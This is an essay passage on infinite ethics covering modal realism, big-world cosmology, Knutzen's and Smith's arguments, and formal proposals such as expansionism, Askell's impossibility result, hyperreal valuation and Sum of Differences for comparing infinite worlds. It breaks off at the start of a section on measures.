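One answer is that Roz doesn't cause Lefty's death. Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, compares the case to Newcomb's problem, in which an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. Hill argues that on Lewis's own view of that problem, you should prevent the evil.

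Lewis's defenders can also grant Heller's conclusion in one sense and deny that it matters. They can say that "Roz must save Righty" works the way some philosophers think claims about knowledge do. On that view, you know in an ordinary conversation that you have hands, even though you can't prove that no demon is deceiving you, because you may ignore the demon. Once someone raises the possibility, the standard rises and you no longer count as knowing. Similarly, "Roz must save Righty" would be true whenever we may ignore people in other worlds, which is nearly always, and false only in unusual discussions about everyone in every world. This should satisfy people who share Lewis's moral outlook, but it won't satisfy an impartial utilitarian, who will ask what entitles us to ignore people as real as ourselves.

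Cresswell replies that Heller has misread the theory. Modal realism is about what possibility is, so for a modal realist "my counterpart saves the child" means only "I might have saved the child". That possibility makes you blameworthy for letting the child drown rather than excusing you, since nobody could blame you for failing to do something impossible.

Cresswell adds that we can define duty in terms of possible worlds without deciding what those worlds are. On one such definition, you ought to do something if some world open to you in which you do it is better than every one in which you don't. Roz then has a duty to save Righty whether the worlds are real places or only abstract descriptions.

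Unlike modal realism, the story of the two planets makes a claim about the actual world that could have been false. If somebody will save Lefty only if Roz does nothing, that is an extra fact about Roz's situation, and it might well affect what she ought to do. Modal realism, if true, is necessarily true, and Cresswell finds it bizarre that a theory about the nature of possibility should change anyone's duties. Cresswell concedes that Lewis may have no good way to distinguish other worlds from disconnected parts of this one. But if Lewis has none, modal realism fails as an account of possibility, and the moral objection isn't needed.

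### Copies in our own universe

These defences of Lewis are much less useful in a big world. The claim that distant regions of our universe contain all the alternatives is an ordinary claim about the actual world that could be false. Cresswell accepts that if modal realism were a hypothesis of that kind, it would have the moral consequences its critics fear. Lewis's recommendation of "an ethics of our own world" doesn't help either. As Knobe and colleagues stress, the distant regions are in the same spacetime as Earth, so an ethics that covered everyone in our world would cover the copies too.

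But the physical version of the argument is weaker in one respect. Heller's second story depends on the link between the electrons, which means that Lefty dies if Righty lives. Distant regions of the universe develop independently, so helping your Ayumi doesn't cause any other Ayumi to lose her rescuer. The copies of you who walk on would have done so anyway.

Knobe and colleagues compare their theory with Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence, which says that everything in your life will happen again infinitely many times. If a novelist's evening will recur for ever, the choice between working on a book and watching a sitcom seems enormously important. Inflation also implies that infinitely many novelists will make the same choice as this one, but infinitely many others will make the opposite choice, so the decision can seem not to matter at all.

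Knobe and colleagues reply that whether it matters what happens here depends on what the person cares about. A woman who wants to go jogging wants to go herself, and it makes no difference to her that infinitely many people like her will go and infinitely many won't. A father who runs to comfort his crying daughter doesn't feel that he is helping only one of infinitely many identical girls, because only this girl is his daughter.

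It is different for someone who cares about a total. A donor who gives to a bird charity to increase the number of goldfinches in the universe can't succeed if there are already infinitely many. Knobe and colleagues ask whether such a donor really cares about the total. It might be enough to add some goldfinches without taking any away, or to have more of them around here.

Some concerns rest on a belief that something is unique. An art collector may prize a painting because nothing else in the world is like it, and a scientist may be proud of being the only person ever to have had a certain insight. In an infinite universe, these beliefs are false if taken literally. The collector could settle for a painting that is the only one of its kind within 10^100 parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years), a tiny distance compared with Tegmark's rough estimate of how far away the nearest copy of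 a person is. Similarly, someone who fears the destruction of our civilization because nothing like humanity would be left anywhere is mistaken, but the copies are no comfort to someone who fears it because they love the people and institutions here.

Knobe and colleagues also contrast eternal inflation with modal realism. A modal realist can't coherently say that reality as a whole would be better if you gave to one cause rather than another, since the full set of worlds could not have been different. Someone who believes in eternal inflation can still say this about the universe, as long as they don't define "better" as "containing a greater total of happiness". Knobe and colleagues suggest, for example, that you do right if you increase the total happiness of some finite group and affect nobody else.

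The many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics falls between the two cases. Pruss (2021) argues that it destroys the part of ethics concerned with consequences, because preventing an evil only shifts which branch you are in. Duties that don't depend on consequences might survive, depending on what happens to a person when the branches split.

Vinding is less worried in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, which discusses a proposal that we should drive with extreme caution to minimize the number of branches in which we injure someone. Vinding replies that too much caution also does harm, so we should try to minimize expected suffering, as we would if there were only one world. This reply assumes that a choice can affect how much suffering there is across all the branches, which Pruss denies. Pruss's claim is hasty if branches have unequal weights,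 because driving carefully could give the branches with accidents less weight even if it doesn't remove them.

### Knutzen's argument

Knutzen states the physical version most fully, under the name "Every History". It combines plenitude, which Knutzen calls the "every history hypothesis", with the "powerlessness hypothesis" that nothing we do affects which finite histories are actual.

In our history, Gavrilo Princip assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and the First World War followed. In another, a copy of Princip did not shoot, and the war never happened. If our Princip had not shot, the universe would still have contained histories of both kinds.

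Knutzen distinguishes between making a local difference and making a global one. You make a local difference when you help Ayumi, because she would have been worse off otherwise. To make a global difference, you would have to change the world's "evaluative profile", meaning everything that bears on how good or bad the world is as a whole. According to Knutzen, you could do this only by changing which histories occur or how often a given kind of history occurs, and you can do neither. If two thirds of your copies help, the laws of physics, not your decision, explain that proportion.

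The argument doesn't require every possible history to occur. Even if only 95 per cent of them do, you have no influence over which ones are missing, so you can't change the overall pattern.

One of Knutzen's three conclusions is that our lives have no global significance. The philosopher Guy Kahane has proposed that a thing's importance in some domain depends on how much difference it makes to the value there. On this view, humans might matter a great deal on a cosmic scale if they were the only intelligent life in the universe. In an infinite universe, they make no difference to the value of the whole. But their lives can still be meaningful, since most of what gives a life meaning, such as worthwhile work and relationships, is local.

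If nobody can improve the universe as a whole, it makes no sense to tell people to try, so any principle that requires us to promote value must be about value "around here". This applies to most moral theories, because even those that put rights and duties first usually include some duty to do good. "Around here" could still be a vast area, perhaps everything we could ever affect.

The last and most contested conclusion is that an infinite universe poses a serious challenge to impersonal consequentialism. This is the view that acts are right because of the value they promote, judged from what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". From that point of view, no place is special. Knutzen therefore asks why it should matter whether you are in a history where Ayumi gets help, since there are histories where she does and histories where she doesn't either way.

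Human extinction raises the same question on a larger scale. In some histories humanity dies out early in the 22nd century, and in others it lasts until late in the 567th. Tarsney and Wilkinson hold that utilitarianism can still favour longer survival in an infinite world. Knutzen accepts this for the sake of argument, but asks why someone with no special concern for our part of the universe should care which of these histories we are in.

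### Smith's moral nihilism

The philosopher Quentin Smith went further and concluded that nothing we do matters. *Two Challenges to Moral Nihilism* (Almeida 2010) sets out his argument, which does rely on infinite sums. Smith assumes that everything has some value, even empty space, and that these values add up. In an infinite universe the total is infinite and no act can change it, a problem known as infinitarian paralysis. Smith calls an act morally indifferent if it makes no difference to the total, so he concludes that every act is. He accepts, among other consequences, that nobody has a right to life and that people have no intrinsic dignity.

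Smith argues in *Moral realism and infinite spacetime imply moral nihilism* that our ordinary sense of purpose is an illusion produced by evolution, since creatures who thought their actions futile would be less likely to survive. He concludes from the same assumptions that his own life is less valuable than his being dead, because a life contains only a finite amount of value, while the particles of a dead body go on having value for ever.

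Almeida replies by imagining a road with infinitely many walls. Each wall is thinner and closer to the next than the one before, so they all fit within two miles. Every wall is worth one unit, and nothing else has value. A bulldozer knocks them down one by one and reaches the end of the road in a finite time. If Smith is right, each demolition leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Almeida infers that, on Smith's view, the world with no walls must be as good as the world with all of them, which is plainly false.

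This inference has a gap. If each demolition leaves the value unchanged, the world after any finite number of demolitions is as good as it was at the start, but it still has infinitely many walls. The walls are all gone only after infinitely many demolitions, and equal value after every finite number of steps does not guarantee equal value after infinitely many. So Smith's premises do not contradict each other here, but they awkwardly imply that a series of acts, each morally indifferent, can destroy everything of value.

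Knutzen gives a simpler reason to reject nihilism, in the style of G. E. Moore, who held that we can be surer of some common-sense beliefs than of any philosophical argument against them. It is much more likely that Smith's argument contains a mistake than that we have no reason to help people in need. Knutzen would accept nihilism only if every attempt to make sense of our reasons to help had failed. This is a good reason to doubt the conclusion, but it doesn't show which step is wrong in Smith's argument or in Knutzen's own.

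### What one act changes

Knutzen is right that your decision about Ayumi changes neither the list of histories nor their frequencies. But whether this Ayumi gets help is a fact about the universe as well as about your street. Suppose a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times, and half the tosses land heads in the long run. If you change the first result, the long-run frequency is still a half, but the sequence is different.

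Two different universes can contain the same kinds of history in the same proportions. To conclude that they are equally good, we must also assume that only kinds and proportions matter to how good a universe is. The conclusion depends on whether an impartial person should accept that assumption.

One reason to accept it is that an impartial person doesn't care about anyone's name or address. If you describe the universe in which you help Ayumi and the one in which you walk on, leaving out all names and addresses, both descriptions include infinitely many people just like Ayumi who get help and infinitely many who don't, in the same proportions. If you have to point and say "this one" to explain why the first universe is better, your concern no longer looks impartial.

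The case against is that impartiality usually means giving everyone's interests equal weight, which is compatible with caring about each person. If you help Ayumi, she is better off and nobody is worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. An impartial person can count this as an improvement for her sake, while agreeing that it would be just as good to help any of her copies. You have to point at Ayumi to say whom you can help, but this doesn't mean you think she matters more than the others.

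The premise also has consequences that are hard to accept. If only kinds and proportions mattered, saving a million people rather than letting them die would make no difference to the value of the universe, since no finite number of lives can change a proportion in an infinite population. In a finite universe with a trillion copies of you and Ayumi, your help would change the share of Ayumis who get help by one in a trillion, and it would probably not add a new kind of history. Yet few people would say that your reason to help her was a trillion times weaker than it would be if she had no copies. Your reason seems to come from what happens to her, and that is the same in an infinite universe.

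Knutzen anticipates part of this reply. Even if an outcome is better whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, Knutzen thinks we can still ask why it matters which history we are in. On this view, our choices are "self-locating rather than world-determining", a little like finding out which of several towns we have woken up in.

But finding out where you are doesn't change any of the towns. Helping Ayumi does change what happens in one region, and no other region changes to make up for it. The picture fits modal realism much better, because on that view the whole set of worlds is the same whatever you do. In a single infinite universe, you determine what happens to the Ayumi in front of you, rather than being moved from a history in which she suffers to one in which she doesn't.

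Every History is therefore a strong objection to a theory that values only the overall pattern of the universe, but a much weaker one to a theory that values the pattern only because of the people in it. Knutzen doesn't claim that the challenge is decisive, and allows that impersonal consequentialism might still be the best theory.

### Duties to the people at hand

Knutzen favours another answer to the challenge, which is that you should help Ayumi because she needs it, not because helping makes the world better. On this view, people have a dignity that we ought to respect by not enslaving or torturing them and by making sure they have enough for a decent life. These duties don't depend on the size of the universe, so if torture happens infinitely often elsewhere, that is terrible, but torture here is no less wrong.

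Attachments provide further reasons. The father has a reason to comfort his own daughter that doesn't apply to her copies, even if he could reach them. Such reasons can extend to humanity as a whole. Knutzen mentions the philosopher Johann Frick, who argues that we should preserve humanity because that is a fitting response to its intrinsic value, not because the world would then contain more good. Samuel Scheffler adds that our projects and traditions are tied to the future of the particular humanity we belong to.

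This is a convincing account of why you should help Ayumi when nothing else is at stake. It is less complete when you can't help everyone. Suppose you could save either one stranger or five strangers on the next island. All six have the same dignity, and you have no attachment to any of them. If you should save the five, the number of people saved must matter somehow, and most non-consequentialists agree that it does. They then need a way to compare amounts of good in an infinite universe, at least in the part where they are acting.

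Lewis faced a similar difficulty. Nolan points out that Lewis rejected consequentialism as an everyday ethics but thought that rational people maximize expected value. These views are consistent only if a good person also values things other than how well things go for everyone, such as being loyal to friends or not being the one who steals. Lewis did not work out a full theory of this kind. He allowed that consequentialism is right "as a limiting case", and Nolan takes him to mean cases in which thousands or millions of innocent lives are at risk.

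### Promoting value around here

Consequentialists can also take a local point of view. Knutzen suggests a rule under which each person should promote value in their own part of the universe. Some consequentialist theories already give different people different goals, for instance by letting parents give more weight to their own children. Philosophers disagree about whether such theories count as consequentialist, since many define consequentialism as the view that everyone should have the same moral goals. Nolan regards this as mostly a question of terminology.

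There are two very different reasons for adopting the local rule. One is that people near us matter more to us, or ought to. A utilitarian can hardly accept this, since it discounts people by distance. It would also be hard to say how near people must be to matter more. Lewis drew the line around our whole world, but if our world is big, that still includes infinitely many copies.

The other reason is that the rest of the universe will be the same whatever we do. On this view, people beyond our reach matter as much as Ayumi does, but they don't affect the decision because none of our options is better or worse for them. The rule follows from impartial concern for everyone and the limits of our influence. A distant copy of you who followed it would look after a different Ayumi, and neither of you would neglect anyone you could have helped.

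Like the causal rule, this version has a problem if our acts have infinitely many effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Jacob Barandes, whom Knutzen cites, have argued that they might, because on certain assumptions almost everything you do eventually causes almost every kind of event in some future galaxy. If so, helping Ayumi and walking on would each have infinitely many good and bad effects, and nobody could tell which effects would come from which act. Knutzen doubts that our influence reaches so far, because our region of the universe is probably heading for a "heat death", a state in which nothing much can happen.

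Even if our influence is finite, an impartial consequentialist still has to explain how helping Ayumi makes the universe better. Totals can't show this, so the consequentialist needs another way to compare the universe where she gets help with the one where she doesn't.

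## Comparing infinite worlds by the places where they differ

Suppose that your choice affects nobody except Ayumi. Then everyone else in the universe does exactly as well whether you help her or walk on. Instead of adding up each universe and comparing the totals, you can go through the two universes person by person and look only at the lives that differ. Helping her is a Pareto improvement, since she gains and nobody loses. The Pareto principle is the claim that every such improvement makes the world better, so it favours helping her however many people live elsewhere. (Knutzen would still ask why it matters, from an impartial point of view, which of these histories is ours.)

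Helping usually costs the helper something, though, and then the Pareto principle gives no verdict. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, describes a choice between saving one person and saving five others in a universe with infinitely many happy people. If we write 1 for each person who lives and 0 for each who dies, the outcomes are

save one: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …

save five: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

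Both rows have the same infinite total. But if you subtract the top row from the bottom one, you get −1 for one person, +1 for each of five others and 0 for everyone else, which adds up to 4. Tarsney and Wilkinson call this method "Sum of Differences". It ranks one world above another if the differences add up to more than zero, whatever order you add them in. Almost every proposal for extending additive theories to infinite worlds agrees with it, and it ends infinitarian paralysis whenever an act affects only finitely many people.

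The condition about order matters when an act affects infinitely many places. If the differences are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on forever, their sum depends on the order in which we add them, as it did with infinitely many goods and bads, so the method doesn't rank the two worlds.

### Vallentyne and Kagan's principles

In 1997 the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed several principles for comparing worlds that differ in infinitely many places. Bostrom explains them with short sequences of numbers, which can stand for the welfare of an immortal person on successive days. A "location" is whatever carries the value, whether a day, a person or a region of space.

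The most basic principle is that a world is better if it contains more value in every finite set of locations. By this test, a world where an immortal's days have values 2, 2, 2, 2, … is better than one where they have values 1, 1, 1, 1, …, as it should be. But it can't rank 2, 2, 2, 2, … against 1, 3, 1, 1, …, because the second day is better in the latter.

Vallentyne and Kagan therefore count a world as better even if it is worse in a few places, provided it makes up for this elsewhere. Starting from any finite set of locations, you must be able to add finitely many more so that the better world has the higher total and keeps it whatever else you add. The sequence of 2s meets this condition because it has the higher total in any set of three or more days.

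This version still fails when each world is better at infinitely many locations. Compare

A: 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …

B: 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

B is better on odd days and A on even days. However many days you have counted, you can put B ahead by adding enough odd ones. Yet A seems clearly better, because at any time after the third day the immortal has had more welfare in total. To get this result, Vallentyne and Kagan let you add days only in unbroken stretches. Any stretch of four days or more contains more welfare in A than in B, even if the immortal has always existed and there was no first day. (Value density gives the same ranking, since the average is 2.5 per day in A and 2 in B.)

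Locations can form unbroken stretches only if they have a natural order. Days and regions of space have one, but people have one only through the times and places they occupy.

### Hotel Hilbert

Bostrom shows why this matters with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. A happy guest has a welfare of 1 and an unhappy guest a welfare of 0. The rooms might look like either of these:

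spread out: 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …

packed together: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …

If the locations are rooms, the packed hotel is better, because every third room contains more welfare than it does in the spread-out hotel and no room contains less.

But the manager can turn one hotel into the other by asking guests to change rooms. In the spread-out hotel, the happy guests in rooms 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on move, in order, to rooms 1, 2, 4, 5 and so on. The unhappy guests in rooms 2, 3, 5, 6 and so on move to rooms 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on. The hotel still has the same guests, and each is as happy as before. If the locations are people, the two hotels are equally good.

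So the Pareto principle for places conflicts with the Pareto principle for people, although the two never conflict in a finite world. The place-based ranking can even favour a change that harms people. Suppose the move tires each happy guest slightly, lowering their welfare from 1 to 0.9. Every three rooms now contain 1.8 units of welfare instead of 1, so the hotel has improved according to Vallentyne and Kagan's principle for ordered locations, even though infinitely many guests are worse off and none is better off.

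This is hard to reconcile with classical utilitarianism, in which people's happiness matters but their location doesn't. Bostrom allows that it could be a fairly small concession for some theories, since it applies only when infinitely many people move.

### How much rearrangement can matter

Under an impartial theory, it shouldn't matter whether a benefit goes to Ayumi or to one of her copies. Philosophers and economists express this as anonymity, the idea that a world is no better or worse if people exchange levels of welfare. Anonymity is compatible with the Pareto principle if it covers only exchanges among finitely many people, but not if it covers all exchanges.

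Suppose there is one person for each integer, with welfare equal to that integer, and everyone's welfare then rises by 1. The Pareto principle implies that this is an improvement, since everyone gains. But the new world still has exactly one person at each level of welfare, so people could also have reached it by exchanging levels. If all such exchanges are neutral, the new world is no better than the old one.

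Wilkinson argues that impartiality requires anonymity only for finite rearrangements. Benefiting one group is no better than benefiting another of the same size, but "the same size" has several meanings for infinite groups. By the pairing method, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, while by density there are half as many, because every second whole number is even. Only someone who has already chosen the pairing method must treat every infinite rearrangement as neutral.

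This answers the charge that rejecting unlimited exchanges makes a theory partial, since anyone who accepts the Pareto principle has to reject them. It doesn't explain why a hotel should get better when its happy guests move closer together. To defend that claim, Wilkinson relies on the problems with tying value to people.

### Askell's impossibility result

Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, shows how large that trouble is. The proof starts from four axioms:

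- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in one while none are worse off, that world is better.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Qualitativeness: the ranking of two worlds depends on what they are like and not on which particular people live in them, so any pair of worlds exactly like them has the same ranking.
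- Permutation: for any pair of worlds, there could be another pair exactly like it in which people have changed roles.

Askell asks us to imagine choosing which of two worlds to create. Each is an endless sea with infinitely many islands and four people on every island. In Clement, the weather is good and three people on each island are happy. In Stormy, there are insects and hurricanes, and only one person on each island is happy. The two worlds have no people in common. Almost everyone would choose Clement.

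Suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy. Both worlds contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, so there are many ways to reassign who is happy and who is miserable.

1. Settle Stormy's people in a world exactly like Clement, called Clement 2. Give the miserable places to everyone who was miserable in Stormy and to every second person who was happy there. The remaining happy people fill the happy places. Nobody has gained and infinitely many have lost, so Stormy is better than Clement 2.
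2. Settle Clement's people in a world exactly like Stormy, called Stormy 2. Everyone who was happy stays happy, and every second miserable person gets a happy place too. Nobody has lost and infinitely many have gained, so Stormy 2 is better than Clement.
3. Clement 2 and Stormy 2 are exactly like the original pair, so Clement 2 is at least as good as Stormy 2.

Clement is therefore at least as good as Stormy, Stormy is better than Clement 2, Clement 2 is at least as good as Stormy 2, and Stormy 2 is better than Clement. By transitivity, Clement is better than itself, which is impossible. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that Stormy can't be at least as good as Clement either. The worlds are therefore incomparable, meaning neither is better and they aren't equally good.

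Askell extends the result to worlds that share some or all of their people, as long as infinitely many are better off in each. Most pairs of infinite worlds are then incomparable. She argues that giving up any of the four axioms would be highly undesirable, but that accepting so much incomparability creates serious puzzles about what we are permitted to do, for non-consequentialists as well as consequentialists. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she said that rejecting an axiom such as Pareto could also change which principles seem true in finite cases, though she did not consider the question urgent.

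Wilkinson adapts the argument to a case where incomparability is especially hard to accept. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and you must let either every second person or every fifth person be killed. If the Pareto principle applies to people, and the other axioms hold, the two outcomes are incomparable. If it applies to places instead, we can say that two deaths in every ten are better than five. Wilkinson therefore accepts the principle for places but not for people.

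Both options have serious drawbacks, but you don't have to accept either to decide whether to help Ayumi. If you can help only finitely many people and move only finitely many, Wilkinson's theory respects the Pareto principle for people as well, and Askell's proof doesn't apply. The dispute matters in practice only if someone's choice can affect infinitely many people.

### Adding up value over growing regions

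A theory that compares places needs a way to match them across worlds. Wilkinson points out that the worlds that could result from one person's options share a past, so we can identify a future place by its distance in space and time from past events. For example, the point one metre in front of you and one second from now is the same place whichever option you choose.

Wilkinson then develops a version of "expansionism", the approach that grew out of Vallentyne and Kagan's work. It compares worlds A and B using a sphere of radius r around a point P, in time as well as space. D(r) is the value inside the sphere in A minus the value inside it in B. World A is better if, for every point P, there is some radius beyond which D(r) stays above zero. If D(r) stays at exactly zero beyond some radius, the worlds are equally good.

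A finite region of space and time can contain only a finite amount of most things we value, such as pleasure, so adding these up region by region gives a finite sum at each step. Ordering people by height or name instead would not work. An infinite universe contains infinitely many people between 169 and 171 centimetres tall, so the first step would produce an infinite sum.

The rule gives the right answer about the line of people, but it works less well in some more ordinary cases. Suppose a family celebrates Christmas in the same house every year for ever. If one generation moves, every later Christmas takes place at the new address, and nothing else changes. Surely this makes the world neither better nor worse. But a sphere that grows from the old house takes in each lost Christmas slightly before its replacement, so D(r) switches between −1 and 0 for ever. If the sphere grows from the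 new house, D(r) switches between +1 and 0, and the rule doesn't give an answer in either case.

To fix this, Wilkinson measures how far each world is ahead and for how long. If you plot D(r) against r, the measure is the area between the graph and zero, counted as negative when B is ahead. A is better if the total area grows towards plus infinity from every starting point, and the worlds are equally good if it stays within fixed limits. This works when a kingdom must choose between two dates, half a year apart, for a festival that will take place every year for ever. The earlier date is better, even if waiting would make the first festival slightly more enjoyable.

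The remedy doesn't seem to make the two Christmas worlds equally good, although Wilkinson believes it does that too. If the houses are a distance d apart, a sphere growing from the old house reaches the nth new Christmas √(n² + d²) − n later than the nth old one. For large n, that gap is about d²/2n. The gaps shrink, but their total grows without limit because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. The area therefore goes to minus infinity if the sphere grows from the old house and to plus infinity if it grows from the new one, so the worlds remain unranked.

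### From rankings to gambles

Even a complete ranking of worlds wouldn't tell us how to choose under uncertainty. Bostrom gives three worlds:

A: 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, …

B: 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, …

C: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

Suppose A, B and C are infinite worlds, with A better than B and B better than C. You can have B for certain, or a gamble that gives you A with probability p and otherwise C. Whether to gamble depends on how much better A is than B, and B than C, and a ranking of the worlds doesn't include those amounts. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work them out from a person's preferences between gambles, but their method doesn't help here because we have no ranking of gambles between infinite worlds.

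Hyperreal numbers could supply the amounts. They extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones that obey the usual rules of arithmetic, so adding 1 to an infinite hyperreal always makes it bigger. Mathematicians can construct each hyperreal from an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. To value a world, Bostrom uses the sequence of its running totals:

1, 1, 1, 1, … has running totals 1, 2, 3, 4, …, which is the hyperreal ω

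1, 3, 1, 1, … has running totals 1, 4, 5, 6, …, which is ω + 2

2, 2, 2, 2, … has running totals 2, 4, 6, 8, …, which is 2ω

Gambles now have expected values. Suppose you can have ω + 2 for certain, or take a gamble that gives ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise. The gamble is worth ω + 3(1 − p), so you should take it if p is less than one third.

Two sequences can each be ahead at infinitely many positions. Hyperreals deal with this with an "ultrafilter", a rule that labels some sets of positions as large and the rest as small. The bigger number is the one that is ahead on a large set. For example, a world with the values 1, −2, 1 repeated for ever has the running totals 1, −1, 0 repeated for ever. It is better than a world of zeros if positions 1, 4, 7, … form a large set, worse if positions 2, 5, 8, … do, and equally good if positions 3, 6, 9, … do. Every suitable ultrafilter labels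 exactly one of these sets as large, but there is no moral reason to prefer one ultrafilter to another.

Mathematicians can use an assumption called the axiom of choice to prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but they can't write down a definition of one. The economists William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed more generally that any ranking that satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity either leaves some pairs of worlds unranked or can't be explicitly described.

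Ord turns the hyperreal idea into a general theory of infinite sums and accepts only claims that hold on every ultrafilter. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is infinitely large and positive on some ultrafilters and infinitely large and negative on others, so there is no fact about which it is. But adding 7 to one of the terms makes the sum exactly 7 greater on every ultrafilter. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether a universe full of good and bad things is good overall, even though there is a definite answer to how much better you made it by helping Ayumi.

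Ord shows that, without a particular ultrafilter, the theory gives the same ranking as the "overtaking criterion" from economics, so it doesn't rank any new pairs of worlds. By that criterion, one stream of welfare is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead for good. The theory adds a measure of how large each total is. For instance, suppose an immortal has a good day on each day whose number is a perfect square, and neutral days otherwise. Those good days are worth about √ω, far less than the ω of a life in which every day is good.

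Time may have a natural starting point, but space has no centre, and the result can depend on which centre you choose. Bostrom gives the example of a row of locations with the values …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. If you start at −1 and work outwards in both directions, the running totals are −1, −3, −5 and so on, which makes the row infinitely bad. If you start at 1, they are 1, 3, 5 and so on, which makes it infinitely good. Ord accepts that the theory needs much more work before it can apply to a realistic universe, and sees no way to apply it to a collection of people without using their positions.

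Combining infinities also raises a problem. The stream 1, 3, 5, … has the value ω² because its running totals are the square numbers. A world with ω units of welfare at every moment seems to be worth ω × ω, which is also ω², even though it is better than the first stream at every moment. Ord leaves both this problem and the problem of fanaticism unsolved.

### Reasoning as if only the affected part existed

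Most decisions need only a simpler rule, which Tarsney and Wilkinson get by extending Sum of Differences to gambles. For each location and each level of value, the rule takes the probability that the location will have that value under the first option, subtracts the probability under the second, and multiplies the difference by the value. The first option is better if the sum of these products is positive in whatever order they are added.

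If both options give a location the same chances, the difference in expected value there is zero, so you can ignore that location. Suppose that two options give everyone in an infinite population, apart from three people, an even chance of a life worth 1 or 0. The first option gives the three people expected values of 2, 1 and 0, and the second gives them 1, 0 and 1. The first option is better because its values for the three people add up to 3, while the second's add up to 2. This is true even if your choice changes which of the other people end up with good lives, as long as it doesn't change their chances.

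It follows that if you can change the chances of what happens at only finitely many locations, you may reason as if nothing else existed. The principle is deliberately modest, and as far as Tarsney and Wilkinson know, every existing proposal for comparing gambles between infinite worlds implies it when combined with Sum of Differences. They use it to defend longtermism, the view that the value of what we do now depends mainly on its effects on the far future. If we can affect only finitely many lives, the usual arguments for protecting humanity's future are as good in an infinite universe as in a finite one.

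### Acts with endless effects

However, our influence may never end. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel and Barandes explain how almost any act could eventually cause almost every kind of event. An earlier version, *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* (2021), follows a photon that bounces off a raised hand and escapes into space.

Eventually the photon hits something, perhaps a speck of dust or a star, and changes it slightly. That object then sends out another particle on a path it would not otherwise have taken, and the process repeats. Some of these chains will stop, but if each interaction disturbs n further particles, about n^m particles are disturbed after m interactions, so Schwitzgebel and Barandes expect at least one chain to continue forever.

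These chains could have effects even after heat death, because particles would still come together by chance. Large groups would form very rarely, but after an extremely long time one would form a whole galaxy. Given endless time, this would happen infinitely often. In one such galaxy, a particle from your chain strikes a radio telescope and sets off an alert. A scientist stops to look and doesn't send the email she was writing, which postpones a hiking trip on which she would have fallen to her death. In another galaxy, raising your hand leads to a scientist's death.

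The argument works only if time continues for ever after heat death, galaxies keep forming at a rate that doesn't fall towards zero, and quantum events remain random when nobody observes them. Schwitzgebel and Barandes think these are natural readings of standard physics, but admit they are speculating. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider random fluctuations after heat death the least far-fetched way for us to have infinite effects, but note that only some versions of the leading cosmological model allow them.

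If the argument is right, it is a serious problem for a theory that compares what would actually happen. Wilkinson discusses a similar problem that starts with an everyday act. If you help an elderly person across a road, you delay some drivers, one of whom conceives a different child that evening as a result. Suppose that the consequences go on for ever and are as likely to be good as bad. As the sphere around you grows, the difference in value between the world where you help and the world where you don't behaves like a random walk, moving up or down by chance at each step. A random walk of this kind keeps returning to zero, however far above zero it starts. So even if you saved a thousand lives at the beginning, neither world would stay better than the other.

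Wilkinson argues that measuring areas solves this, because the chance that the total area lies between any two fixed limits shrinks to zero, so the area must tend to plus or minus infinity. But an area can grow ever larger while still switching between positive and negative. The area under a random walk does this with probability 1, so the two worlds remain unranked. The walk keeps making longer excursions on both sides of zero, and some of them enclose more area than everything before them.

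Tarsney and Wilkinson have a better answer, which is to compare chances instead of actual outcomes. As far as you know, any particular scientist after heat death has the same chances of being saved or killed whether or not you raise your hand, so she doesn't affect the comparison. Helping Ayumi affects her predictably and everyone in those distant galaxies unpredictably, so you still have your reason to help her.

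Infinite effects that we can predict are much harder to deal with. If our descendants might create infinitely many people, in new universes or on computers, anything that helps humanity survive makes those populations more likely. When all those lives would be good, Tarsney and Wilkinson can still rank the options. In their ranking, raising the chance of such a population from 50 to 51 per cent outweighs any finite loss.

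Their principle gives no verdict when the population would include infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. It also gives none when we can make a future society more equal by changing the pattern of welfare from 2, 6, 2, 6, … to 3, 4, 3, 4, …. A theory that considers places could rank the unequal society higher because its average welfare is higher, but only by letting people's positions matter, as in Hotel Hilbert.

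The choices that matter most to longtermists are those that affect whether humanity survives and what it comes to value. These choices are also the most likely to have predictable infinite effects. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that such effects would strengthen the case for longtermism if we could compare them. If we couldn't, perhaps no option in these choices would be better than any other, and they accept that this would be a good reason to reject the additive theory of value they set out to defend.

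## Weighting copies by a measure

Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule compares the chances of what will happen at each place, but in a big world it isn't obvious where those chances come from. Suppose that Ayumi is ill and you have two drugs. One cures 99 patients in every 100 and kills one, and the other cures one and kills 99. The first is clearly better. But infinitely many patients just like Ayumi have taken each drug, and for both drugs infinitely many recovered and infinitely many died, so the counts are all the same.

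A common response is that the outcomes don't all happen to the same degree, or with the same frequency. If recoveries have 99 per cent of the weight with one drug and 1 per cent with the other, you should choose the first drug, however many copies have each outcome.

### What a measure has to do

A measure gives each set of places, branches or observers a weight of zero or more, and gives the whole collection a weight of 1. If two sets have no members in common, their joint weight is the sum of their separate weights. You can then score an act by

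w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

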